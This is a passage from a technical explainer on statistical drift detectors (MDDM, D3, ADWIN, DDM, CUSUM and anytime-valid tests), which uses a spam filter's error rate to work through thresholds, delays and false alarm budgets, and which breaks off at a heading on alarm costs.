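A window 20 times as long only doubled the delay. Dilution explains much of this, because the longer window fills more slowly but needs a smaller fall to raise an alarm. The swap also took about 50 observations, which delayed the alarm at every window size. For a change this large, a long window adds little delay, and it can detect falls that a window of 25 observations can't.

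**MDDM** (McDiarmid Drift Detection Method) follows the steps of FHDDM but gives newer predictions more weight so that a change shows up sooner (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017, *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*). In the simplest version, the oldest prediction in the window has a weight of 1 and each later one has 0.01 more. The detector compares the current weighted accuracy with the highest so far, and the threshold for the drop is √(Σv<sub>i</sub>² × ln(1/δ) / 2), where v<sub>i</sub> is a prediction's share of the total weight. With equal weights, Σv<sub>i</sub>² is 1/n and the threshold is the same as FHDDM's. Unequal weights raise the threshold because the average effectively depends on fewer predictions. In a window of 100, the newest prediction counts almost twice as much as the oldest, and the threshold rises by about 2%.

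The benefit was correspondingly small. With one type of classifier, this version of MDDM took an average of 38.6 observations to detect a sudden drift, compared with 40.7 for FHDDM, and 72 to detect a gradual drift, compared with 79. It also raised more false alarms, with 0.21 per stream against 0.10 for sudden drifts and 0.27 against 0.17 for gradual ones. The researchers used a window of 25 for sudden drifts and 100 for gradual drifts because these sizes gave short delays and few errors. For real data, where nobody knew when the drifts occurred, they chose 25 because it gave the best accuracy. A new user who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect can't choose the window this way, and would probably see longer delays.

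*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019) introduced **D3** (Discriminative Drift Detector), which compares inputs and needs no labels. As *SUDS* (2024) explains, the window holds w older observations followed by ρw newer ones, so w = 100 and ρ = 0.1 would mean 100 old and 10 new. D3 assigns 0 to the old observations and 1 to the new ones, then trains a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell them apart. It measures the classifier's success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new observation a higher score than a randomly chosen old one. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guess, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and D3 raises an alarm when the AUC reaches a threshold between the two.

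A small ρ lets new behaviour fill its part of the window quickly, but an AUC based on 10 new observations is very noisy. Short windows are also risky when each observation has many features, because a classifier can then separate two groups that differ only by chance, unless the detector tests it on held-out observations. As Khan and Sadaoui point out, D3 detects only linear patterns because its classifier is simple. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore also tried a decision tree. When each alarm triggered retraining of a simple model, the tree version led to better accuracy than the logistic regression version on most of their 11 streams. However, a stronger model that they retrained on a fixed schedule, without a detector, was even more accurate on many of those streams.

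There is little evidence that any of these comparisons is best in general. Khan and Sadaoui tested KSWIN, MDDM, D3 and three other window-based detectors with windows of 50, and got nearly the same results for most of them. They measured how well a classifier performed when it retrained after each alarm, which is only loosely related to how soon or how reliably a detector finds a change.

### Several sizes at once

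An owner who wants to catch both large sudden changes and small lasting ones can run a short and a long window side by side. Pesaranghader and colleagues did this with FHDDMS, which runs FHDDM on the latest 25 predictions and the latest 100. It raises an alarm if accuracy in either window falls far enough below that window's highest so far. The table gives averages over 100 runs with one classifier, on a stream with four sudden drifts and a stream with three gradual ones.

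| Detector | Delay, sudden drift | Delay, gradual drift | Gradual drifts missed, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHDDM, window of 25 | 41 | 423 | 0.78 |
| FHDDM, window of 100 | 48 | 145 | 0.03 |
| FHDDMS, both windows | 41 | 143 | 0.03 |

The pair of windows did about as well as the better single window in each case. For an owner who can use only one size, the table suggests that choosing the shorter window is the worse mistake. The longer window delayed detection of sudden drifts by 8 observations, while the shorter one delayed detection of gradual drifts by nearly 280 and missed about a quarter of them.

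FHDDMS took about four times as long to run as FHDDM with a window of 100, but still only about a second for 100,000 predictions. It needed little extra memory, because the short window is part of the long one. More importantly, every extra window is another test that can raise a false alarm. If three windows each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one raises one is up to 0.3% per comparison. To keep the total at 0.1%, the owner can allow each window a third of that chance, which raises z<sub>α</sub> from 3.09 to 3.40 and makes each window about 15% longer. Windows of 165, 550 and 1,910 messages would then detect rises from 10% to 30%, 20% and 15% respectively, each with 90% power. This correction is slightly too cautious, because the windows share messages and so their false alarms often coincide.

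An extra 15% is a modest increase for a twelvefold range of window sizes. The benefit would be much smaller if the sizes were close together, because windows of 1,600 and 1,700 messages contain almost the same evidence. Sizes that grow by a factor of three or four seem sensible, since each step then roughly halves the smallest change the monitor can detect. The ADWIN algorithm takes the idea further by automatically adjusting the length of a single window and testing many ways to split it.

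## Letting the window set its own length

An owner who runs several windows side by side still has to choose their sizes. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) instead keeps a single window that grows while the data look stable and drops its oldest part when they appear to change. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). The MOA software and River, a Python library for streaming data, both include it, and researchers still compare new detectors against it.

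### How ADWIN decides where to cut

Each time an observation arrives, ADWIN does the following:

1. It adds the observation to the window.
2. It splits the window at every possible point into an older part with n<sub>0</sub> observations and a newer part with n<sub>1</sub>, and compares the two means.
3. If the means differ by at least a threshold, ε<sub>cut</sub>, at any split, it drops the oldest observations and tests again, until no split shows such a difference.

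Most users treat it as an alarm when the window drops data. Anyone programming the method from the original paper should follow the text rather than the pseudocode, which reverses the loop condition and would keep dropping data until the two parts differed. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) print the loop correctly in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*.

The threshold depends on the lengths of the two parts and on δ, a small probability that the owner chooses to limit false alarms. The first of two versions comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

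ε<sub>cut</sub> = √( ln(4/δ′) / 2m ), where m = 1 / (1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>) and δ′ = δ/n

n is the length of the whole window, and dividing δ by n corrects for the many splits that ADWIN tests. Suppose the window holds 1,000 of the spam filter's results, split into two halves of 500, and δ = 0.05. Then m is 250, δ′ is 0.00005, and the threshold ε<sub>cut</sub> is √(11.3/500), or about 0.15. The filter's error rate would have to rise from 10% to 25%, for example, to reach that threshold. If the newer part holds only 50 of the 1,000 results, the threshold rises to about 0.34. ADWIN can therefore detect a very large change after a few observations, but needs more observations to detect a smaller change.

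This threshold, like FHDDM's, allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, but a filter that errs 10% of the time has a variance of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second version uses σ², the variance that ADWIN measures in the window:

ε<sub>cut</sub> = √( (2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/3m) × ln(2/δ′), where δ′ = δ/ln n

The first term is a multiple of the standard deviation of the difference between the means. The second raises the threshold for short windows, where the normal approximation is poor. For the same two halves, the terms are 0.064 and 0.015, so the threshold is about 0.08. Part of the reduction comes from dividing δ by ln n instead of n. Dividing by n would give a threshold of about 0.12. Bifet and Gavaldà used the smaller correction in their experiments and justify it by noting that their efficient version tests only about log n splits.

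Descriptions of ADWIN often call m the harmonic mean of the two lengths, as Assis and Souza (2025) do in *ADWIN-U*. The true harmonic mean is twice m, or 500 in this example. A programmer who used the harmonic mean would set the threshold about a third too low.

### What the theorem promises

Bifet and Gavaldà prove two statements about each time step, assuming that the observations are independent and lie between 0 and 1. If the mean has not changed within the window, ADWIN shrinks the window with probability at most δ. If the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε<sub>cut</sub> at some split, ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part, or to something shorter, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second statement needs twice the threshold because sampling noise can make the measured difference smaller than the true one. With the Hoeffding form and two halves of 500 observations,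 it covers only differences above 0.3. ADWIN will often detect smaller differences, but without a guarantee.

The false alarm limit is weaker than it sounds because it applies to each step separately. With δ = 0.05, it allows a false alarm at one step in 20, or 5,000 in a stream of 100,000 observations. Bifet and Gavaldà ran ADWIN on streams of 100,000 random bits with a constant share of ones. The proportion of steps with a false alarm stayed below δ in every case, and far below it when ones were rare, as one would expect from a cautious threshold and from windows that hardly differ from one step to the next. Still, an owner can't treat δ as the chance of a false alarm over a month of monitoring.

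Komiyama and colleagues also found a gap in the proof. It assumes the window's length is fixed in advance, but the length depends on the data, because a window grows long only when earlier tests find nothing. They fix this with a bound that covers every possible window in a stream of T observations, setting δ = 1/T³. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole stream is then at most 2/T, or 1 in 50,000 for T = 100,000. However, the threshold is much higher. With their formula, two halves of 500 observations each would have to differ by 0.37, compared with 0.15 before.

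Their main results concern how closely the window's mean tracks the true mean. If the true mean changes abruptly M times, the total error over the stream grows roughly as √(MT), whatever the size of the changes, because a change too small for ADWIN to detect hardly distorts its estimate. This is useful for estimating the current error rate, but it doesn't guarantee that ADWIN will report a small change.

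### Storing a long window

A window that grows for months could fill the memory, and testing every split would become slow. The practical version, which Bifet and Gavaldà call ADWIN2, therefore stores summaries in buckets. In the form for real-valued data, each new observation gets its own bucket, which records a count and a sum. When the number of buckets of one size exceeds a set limit, say five, ADWIN2 merges the two oldest into a bucket twice as large. Bucket sizes are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with larger buckets holding older observations. A window of a million observations needs 18 sizes, or at most 90 buckets. Memory grows as O(log W), where W is the window length.

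ADWIN2 tests only the splits between buckets. This makes little difference for recent data, where the buckets are small. An older bucket covers up to about a quarter of the time since its newest observation, so ADWIN2 can place an old change only roughly. In the window of a million observations, the largest buckets hold 131,072 each.

*Optimizing ADWIN for Steady Streams* presents ADWIN++, which also drops buckets when a stream has few or no drifts, and reports about 80% lower memory use. ADWIN needs so little memory for one error stream that the saving hardly matters. It could matter to someone who runs thousands of detectors, but dropping buckets discards some evidence about normal behaviour.

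### Compared with fixed windows

Bifet and Gavaldà next tested how well ADWIN's mean tracked a changing share of ones. The share followed a triangular or square wave across a million bits, with a short cycle in some streams and a long one in others. They compared the average error of ADWIN's estimate with that of fixed windows of 32 to 8,192 bits.

For each cycle length, the best fixed window was a certain fraction of the cycle. ADWIN was sometimes slightly worse than that window but often better than all the fixed ones. It also beat every fixed window whose size was badly wrong for the cycle. This is good evidence that people can use ADWIN instead of guessing how fast the data will change. However, the experiment measured estimation error, and a detector can track a mean well but still raise its alarm late.

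### Compared with a detector that remembers everything

For detection itself, Bifet and Gavaldà compared their method with a different one, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) of Gama, Medas and colleagues. After i predictions since its start or last alarm, DDM computes the error rate p<sub>i</sub> and its standard deviation s<sub>i</sub> = √(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)/i). It stores the values p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub> from when p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> was lowest. It gives a warning when p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>, and raises an alarm when it reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>.

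DDM has no window, so its average includes everything since the last alarm. After a long stable period, new errors barely move that average. The standard deviation also shrinks, which makes DDM more sensitive, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of predictions. To show the effect, the table gives the number of messages each detector would need to reach its threshold after the spam filter's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, ignoring random variation. ADWIN uses the variance form with δ = 0.002, the default in MOA and River.

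| Stable messages before the rise | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | Never |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 920 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 920 |

The more messages DDM processes before a change, the longer it takes to detect that change, without limit. ADWIN benefits from more old messages at first, because they make its estimate of the old error rate more precise. With only 1,000 old messages, its threshold stays above 5 percentage points no matter how many new ones arrive.

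The experiment showed the same pattern. The share of ones in each stream stayed at 20% until the last 1,000 bits, then rose steadily. Bifet and Gavaldà set δ so that ADWIN raised false alarms as often as DDM. In streams of a million bits, ADWIN detected a slow rise in 83% of runs and DDM in 5%. DDM did better in short streams. The gentlest slope added 10 percentage points over the 1,000 bits, which produced an average of about 50 extra ones. To detect the change after a million bits, DDM would have needed roughly 800, so many of its few detections in those streams were probably luck. After 1,000 stable bits, it would have needed only about 57.

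An owner could restart DDM at intervals to limit its memory, but would then have to choose a window length again. EDDM, a later variant, tracks the average distance between errors instead of the error rate. Khan and Sadaoui consider it better than DDM for gradual drift but more sensitive to noise.

### What the owner still has to choose

ADWIN's main setting is δ rather than a window length. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tried several values of δ on artificial streams. With δ = 0.002, ADWIN raised no false alarms before the drift, while with δ = 0.001 it sometimes missed an abrupt drift altogether. Halving δ raises the threshold by only a few per cent, so the formula alone can't explain such a sharp difference. More likely, the drift was already close to the limit of what this version of ADWIN could detect.

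Dasari's settings also include a window size of 500. If that was an upper limit, it removed ADWIN's main advantage. With the model's initial error rate of about 24%, two halves of 250 would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change. The gradual drift took 1,000 steps, so the means of two neighbouring halves would differ by at most about a quarter of the total change. The error rate would have to rise by more than 80 points, which is impossible from 24%. Dasari concludes that ADWIN cannot detect gradual drift, but the window limit may explain that result.

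Short streams cause the same difficulty even when the window's length has no limit. *AdaptLSTM (2026)* reports that neither ADWIN nor DDM raised an alarm in any of four tests on forecasts of computing workloads. The sudden-drift test had 300 samples. With the paper's δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding form requires the means of two 150-sample halves to differ by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The River software library also ignores splits that leave fewer than five observations on one side, and it runs the test only once every 32 observations by default. The wait between tests can delay detection by up to 31 observations, as Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Blind Spot Paradox*. This extra delay is negligible for a rise from 10% to 15%, which takes about 1,000 messages to detect anyway. But if every answer suddenly turned wrong, ADWIN would need only about 12 messages, and waiting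 for the next test could more than double the delay.

The wait between tests matters most when the monitored model corrects itself. Minato and colleagues paired ADWIN with an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keeps learning and replaces trees that go wrong. The forest recovers so fast that a drift causes only a short burst of errors. When ADWIN tested every 32 observations, it missed more than half of the drifts that initially raised the error rate by over 35 percentage points. When it tested after every observation, it missed fewer than 5% of the drifts that initially raised the rate by over 30 points. Testing more often also increases the risk of false alarms. Each of the forest's ten trees has its own ADWIN detector, and when these tested at every step, the forest replaced a tree about once every 170 observations even though nothing had changed.

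ADWIN still takes a long time to detect slow drift. In the earlier example, the filter's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage point a day for 50 days, with 100 messages a day. If ADWIN has already processed 10,000 stable messages, the difference between the older and newer parts of its window would reach the threshold on about day 46, when the error rate is already 14.6%. Comparing adjacent seven-day windows would barely have revealed the rise. ADWIN does better because the older part of its window still includes data from before the rise.

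After an alarm, ADWIN drops much of that older part. As with a restarted reference, it then compares later error rates with behaviour that has already got worse, so an owner who wants to catch departures from the model's behaviour at release also needs a frozen reference. The owner should check the direction of each change too, since ADWIN also responds to improvements.

ADWIN also assumes that measurements lie between 0 and 1. Any that don't have to be rescaled, which users sometimes forget. *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection (2025)* illustrates ADWIN with two windows whose means are 4.34 apart, a difference the formula doesn't allow for. It also leaves out the correction for testing many splits.

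Dependence between observations is harder to fix. If near-identical spam makes the filter's errors come in runs of ten, 1,000 results carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The threshold for two equal halves should be about 0.33 instead of 0.08, so ADWIN with the usual formula will raise many false alarms. Observations in real streams can be strongly dependent. On a stream of forest cover types, Gower-Winter and colleagues found that repeating the previous observation's correct label was right 91.4% of the time.

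### Recent tests

Benchmarks from 2026 mostly show that ADWIN finds many drifts quickly but raises too many alarms. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN ranked first for the share of drifts found and was among the fastest, but also among the most prone to false alarms. In a separate test on one artificial stream with gradual drifts, they show how much the results depend on the monitored model. The table compares ADWIN with DDM and with CUSUM, Page's cumulative sum, for two of the models: naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Delays cover only the drifts that the detector found.

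| Model | Detector | Observations between false alarms | Delay | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

ADWIN's false alarms were much rarer than the one in 500 steps that δ = 0.002 permits. At these rates, a filter that handles 10,000 messages a day would still raise at least one false alarm a day. At 100 messages a day, the owner would see one every two or three months, which may well be acceptable. DDM's false alarm rate was far less predictable, and was about 170 times as high on the tree as on naive Bayes.

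Default settings make it hard to tell a better detector from a more sensitive one. In one comparison, Minato and colleagues had to make ADWIN 45 times stricter to match CUSUM's rate of false alarms. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested detectors both at their defaults and after tuning them to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams. Each stream had 20,000 observations, and any change came halfway through. At the default settings, ADWIN raised false alarms in 18% of runs, DDM in 65% and EDDM in 100%. ADWIN also missed 60% of the changes in one family of streams, where the drift lowered the accuracy of a model that never adapted by about 5 points.

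After tuning, ADWIN still missed 60% of those changes. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried. Page–Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, stopped raising them only when its threshold was so high that it missed every change in that family. ADWIN therefore did better than the other detectors on the error stream after tuning, though there were only ten runs per family. A lasting drift of 5 points should be detectable within about 1,000 observations, but the monitored model kept learning, so its error rate probably fell again before ADWIN had enough evidence.

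Rare events are another weakness of ADWIN. Dasari tested it on card fraud data in which 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, and each alarm drew on a fixed budget of retrainings. In 51 of 54 configurations, false alarms used up the whole budget before the drift. Dasari attributes this to the volatile error stream. The original experiment had fewer false alarms when 1s were rare, but its bits were independent and had a constant mean, and errors on real transactions may have neither property.

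Gower-Winter and colleagues make a more basic criticism. Their argument that an alarm reflects the choice of windows also applies to adaptive windows. Testing every split helps with a sudden change, because one of the splits falls at or near the moment of change. A steady slope has no such moment, and where ADWIN cuts depends on its threshold. They also compared ADWIN with a rule that restarted the model at regular intervals. With naive Bayes, the restarts gave better accuracy on 8 of 11 streams. With Hoeffding trees, ADWIN was better on 6. These results are evidence against using ADWIN to trigger retraining, but they don't show whether its alarms were correct.

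### Newer variants

Some successors keep the adaptive window but change what goes into it. ADWIN-U, by Assis and Souza, monitors without labels by running several ADWIN detectors on statistics of the inputs, such as skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) or kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). On several real data streams, classifiers that retrained after its alarms were more accurate than those that relied on ordinary ADWIN. Skewness and kurtosis can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

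PUDD, from *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, monitors a classifier's uncertainty about its predictions and groups the values into buckets that adapt to the data. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that this measure always changes when the error rate does, and can change even when the error rate stays the same. PUDD may therefore warn earlier, but it may also raise alarms about harmless changes.

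Other methods set the length by a different rule. OPTWIN, which also adapts its window, found no drifts in some of the data in Iovine and colleagues' benchmark, so they had to leave OPTWIN out of parts of the analysis. ProDrift, a detector for business process logs, adjusts its window to how varied the recent traces are. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions (2026)* runs a CUSUM on a weighted mixture of predictions from windows of different lengths, instead of committing to one length. Long windows predict best in stable periods, so ordinary weighting would favour them and leave the detector poorly suited to detecting a change. The method therefore keeps the weights nearly equal while there is little evidence of a change, and shifts weight to the most useful lengths as the evidence grows.

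## Setting the threshold from a false alarm budget

The δ in ADWIN and the α in the fixed window formula both limit the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison, but a monitor makes comparisons for as long as it runs. An owner who tests the spam filter every hour at the common 5% level runs 8,760 tests a year. If the tests are independent and the filter never changes, about 438 of them will raise a false alarm, or one every 20 hours on average.

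Tests on sliding windows aren't independent. If each hourly test covers the last 24 hours, it shares 23 hours of messages with the test before it, so a chance fluctuation that triggers one alarm will often trigger the next few. The expected total is still 438 alarms a year, but for a roughly normal test statistic they come in about 100 clusters, averaging about four alarms each. Testing every minute would produce 60 times as many alarms but far fewer than 60 times as many clusters. The owner therefore can't tell much from the 5% level about how often the monitor will interrupt them.

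A better specification is the mean time between false alarms, which statisticians call the average run length. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, notes that Page already used this measure in 1954. The owner chooses a minimum, γ, and sets the threshold to achieve it. If γ is 10,000 messages, a filter that handles 100 messages a day will raise a false alarm about every 100 days. A filter that handles 10,000 messages a day needs a γ of one million for the same interval.

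A false alarm can come well before the mean time. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution for many detectors. With a mean of 10,000 messages, the chance of a false alarm is then about 10% in the first 1,000 messages and 63% in the first 10,000. Exact formulas for the mean rarely exist when windows overlap, but the owner can replay a record of normal behaviour and adjust the threshold until alarms are rare enough. The record has to be much longer than γ, because estimating the mean to within about 20% takes around 25 false alarms, or some 250,000 messages at γ = 10,000.

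### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Page's cumulative sum, CUSUM, needs no window. To detect a rise in the filter's error rate from 10% to 15%, it keeps a running score, W, which starts at zero. After each message, it does the following:

1. It adds the log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at a 15% error rate than at 10%. A wrong answer adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405, and a right one adds ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057.
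2. If W is now below zero, it resets W to zero.
3. If W has reached the threshold h, it raises an alarm.

In symbols, W<sub>n</sub> = max(0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + ln[f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)/f<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)]), where f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub> are the probabilities of the result x<sub>n</sub> before and after the change.

About seven right answers cancel the effect of one wrong answer on W. At a 10% error rate, W falls by an average of 0.011 per message and keeps returning to zero. At 15%, it rises by an average of 0.012 per message until it reaches the threshold.

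The reset prevents a long run of normal messages from delaying the alarm. Without it, 10,000 normal messages would take W down to about −109, and the changed filter would need almost 9,000 messages to bring it back to zero. DDM, which averages everything since its last alarm, has a similar weakness. The reset also means that W always equals the strongest evidence for a change at any past moment, so CUSUM covers every possible length of detection window but stores only one number.

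### The shortest possible delay

Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, the best achievable delay is about

ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old one. D is the average log likelihood ratio per observation after the change, so for the filter it is 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, each new observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and a detector has to collect ln γ units before it stops.

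The delay in this result is a worst case. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that Lorden averaged the delay after the change but assumed the worst moment for the change and the worst observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change when W is zero. The table applies the formula to several rises in the error rate.

| Rise in error rate | KL divergence | Delay, one false alarm in 10,000 | Delay, one false alarm in 100,000 |
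|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.1537 | 60 | 75 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.0444 | 207 | 259 |
| 10% to 15% | 0.0122 | 753 | 941 |
| 10% to 12.5% | 0.0032 | 2,840 | 3,550 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only (ln 10)/D messages to the detection delay. For a rise from 10% to 15%, that is 188 messages, or about two days at 100 messages a day. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the change. Halving the rise from 5 points to 2.5 multiplies the delay by 3.8. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves an upper bound that scales in the same way for a detector that isn't told the new distribution. If the mean shifts by at least Δ, the delay is at most a constant times (1 + ln γ)/Δ².

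The formula predicts how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer more accurately than it predicts the delay itself. A threshold of h = ln γ guarantees a mean time between false alarms of at least γ, but for small changes it is far higher than necessary. By a standard approximation, h = ln 10,000 = 9.21 gives the filter roughly a million messages between false alarms. An owner who lowers the threshold until the mean is actually 10,000 can expect to detect the rise to 15% after about 310 messages instead of 753. For a mean of 100,000, the delay is about 490 messages instead of 941. Moving from 10,000 to 100,000 therefore adds about 180 messages of delay with the lowered thresholds, close to the 188 added with h = ln γ.

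No other detector can beat those lower figures on Lorden's measure. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal for every γ if its threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of exactly γ. Other methods can do better on other measures. The Shiryaev–Roberts method, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times instead of taking the largest, has a shorter average delay when the change comes late. That may suit a model that runs for months before its behaviour changes.

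Richer measurements can shorten the delay far more than a looser threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses 33 measurements per token to detect when a language model starts making things up in an answer. The paper estimates D at about 3.5, nearly 300 times the spam filter's figure. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The estimate depends on a simplified model of the measurements, so a real detector may well be slower. A large D explains how a monitor with a very strict threshold, such as the 12 standard deviations in one rule for language model APIs, can still react quickly.

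### When the new behaviour is unknown

CUSUM doesn't require choosing a window, but the owner has to specify the old and new distributions, and the basic version assumes independent observations. With the settings above, W tends to rise only if the error rate exceeds 12.4%. If the rate goes from 10% to 12%, W still tends to fall, so CUSUM raises an alarm only when enough errors happen to cluster.

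Misestimating the old error rate is more dangerous. If the filter's normal rate is really 11%, a threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm about every 50,000 messages instead of every million. An estimate from 1,000 messages is often wrong by a percentage point, so CUSUM needs a long reference period even though it has no reference window.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test doesn't require knowing the new error rate in advance. For every possible starting point, it finds the rate that best fits the results since then and measures the evidence for a change to that rate. If the last m messages have an error rate of p̂, the evidence is m times the KL divergence between p̂ and 10%. For example, 18 errors in the last 60 messages and 113 in the last 753 both just reach 9.21. The test therefore covers short and long windows together, but its threshold has to be somewhat higher than CUSUM's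 because random variation has more ways to trigger a false alarm.

The calculation grows with every message, so practical versions consider only starting points within a recent window. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, explain that this window must be at least as long as CUSUM's expected delay. With γ = 10,000, Lorden's formula gives a minimum window of about 750 messages for a rise to 15% and about 2,800 for a rise to 12.5%.

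Their own method uses a shorter window, the latest w observations, to estimate the new distribution. It then uses that estimate to calculate the log likelihood ratio of the next observation and updates W as usual. The estimate excludes the observation being tested, because including it would inflate the ratio. With that observation excluded, h = ln γ still guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least γ. The best w grows only with the square root of ln γ, and for the filter their formula gives about 175 messages. The owner still has to know the old distribution and set a minimum size of change.

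Xie and colleagues simulated a measurement whose mean shifted by one standard deviation. A GLR test with a window of 30 detected the shift sooner than their method, but one with a window of 10 was much slower. When the shift was only 0.3 standard deviations, their method was faster than the GLR test. If false alarms had to be very rare, it was also faster than a CUSUM designed for the smallest permitted shift, 0.1 standard deviations.

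They also ran every window length from 1 to 15 at once, raising an alarm when any of them reached the threshold. This did nearly as well as the best single length. Their guarantee then requires a threshold of ln(15γ) instead of ln γ, an increase of 2.7. For the spam filter, that would add about 220 messages to the delay, which is not negligible but is reasonable for not having to guess w.

### Letting the algorithm choose the threshold

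Lu and colleagues argue against any fixed threshold. They prove that no single threshold gives the best accuracy for every dataset, model and retraining method, and that the best sequence of thresholds that can change over time does at least as well as the best fixed one. The second result is weak because a fixed threshold is itself a sequence that never changes. It also doesn't establish whether an algorithm can find the best sequence while the stream is still running.

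Their algorithm, Dynamic Threshold Determination, treats each alarm as an experiment. It runs three models side by side on the next few batches of data and adjusts the threshold according to which is the most accurate:

- If a model retrained on the batch before the alarm wins, the alarm probably came late, so the algorithm lowers the threshold to the previous batch's statistic.
- If a model retrained on the batch that raised the alarm wins, the threshold stays the same.
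- If the original model wins, the alarm was probably false, so the algorithm raises the threshold to just above the value that triggered it.

This reduced the number of alarms on the airline data from 36 to three. The largest gains in accuracy came with neural networks. On an artificial stream called Sine, accuracy with KSWIN rose from 77.7% to 94.1%. Most other combinations of detector, model and dataset improved too, often by only one or two percentage points. Accuracy fell in some cases, such as from 55.6% to 52.2% on the airline data with a detector called HDDM-A and a simple model that learned only after alarms. Lu and colleagues suggest that in such cases one of the three models usually wins the short comparison by luck. However, varying the length of the comparison from one to ten batches made little difference.

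The method suits a system that retrains automatically and gets its labels quickly. It doesn't let an owner set a false alarm budget, because it is designed for accuracy and guarantees no mean time between false alarms. It can also raise the threshold after a correct alarm. If the filter has changed but retraining on one batch makes it worse, the original model performs better and the threshold rises, which makes the next change of that kind harder to detect.

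### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms only if the number of observations is fixed in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α however long it runs. One such test raises an alarm when a running likelihood ratio reaches 1/α. On unchanged data, the ratio's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

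Xie, who proposed monitoring refusals and user corrections, considers anytime-valid methods well suited to deployed language models, because people query these models repeatedly and use their outputs selectively. Xie gives no figures for the delay, but the spam filter shows that it can be long. Suppose the owner starts one test at release with α = 5% and never resets it. The log likelihood ratio has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, but it tends to fall while the filter works normally, so later changes take longer to detect. After 10,000 normal messages it stands at about −109, and a rise to 15% then takes about 9,150 messages to detect.

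Starting a new test at every message solves this problem. Lorden proved that if each test has at most a chance α of ever raising a false alarm, the collection runs for at least 1/α observations on average before one of them does. When the tests use likelihood ratios, this collection is CUSUM. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* also relies on restarts for its limit on the delay. With restarts, however, a false alarm will eventually occur.

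An owner who wants restarts and a 5% limit for as long as the filter runs can divide the 5% among the tests. For example, the test that starts at message k could get 5%/(k(k+1)), since these shares add up to 5%. To detect a change after 10,000 messages, the newest test needs ln(10,000 × 10,001/0.05) = 21.4 units of evidence, which takes about 1,750 messages. After a million messages, it takes about 2,500. By the same formula, a budget of one false alarm in 10,000 messages gives a delay of 753 messages.

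Whether the lifetime limit is worth that delay depends on what an alarm triggers. Xie lists possible responses ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature. If an alarm automatically takes a model out of service, even one false alarm in its lifetime may be too many. If an alarm only leads someone to read 50 recent answers, a mean time between false alarms is the more sensible target. An owner can also use both responses with a single CUSUM score by setting a low threshold for the review and a higher one for the shutdown.

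### What false and late alarms cost

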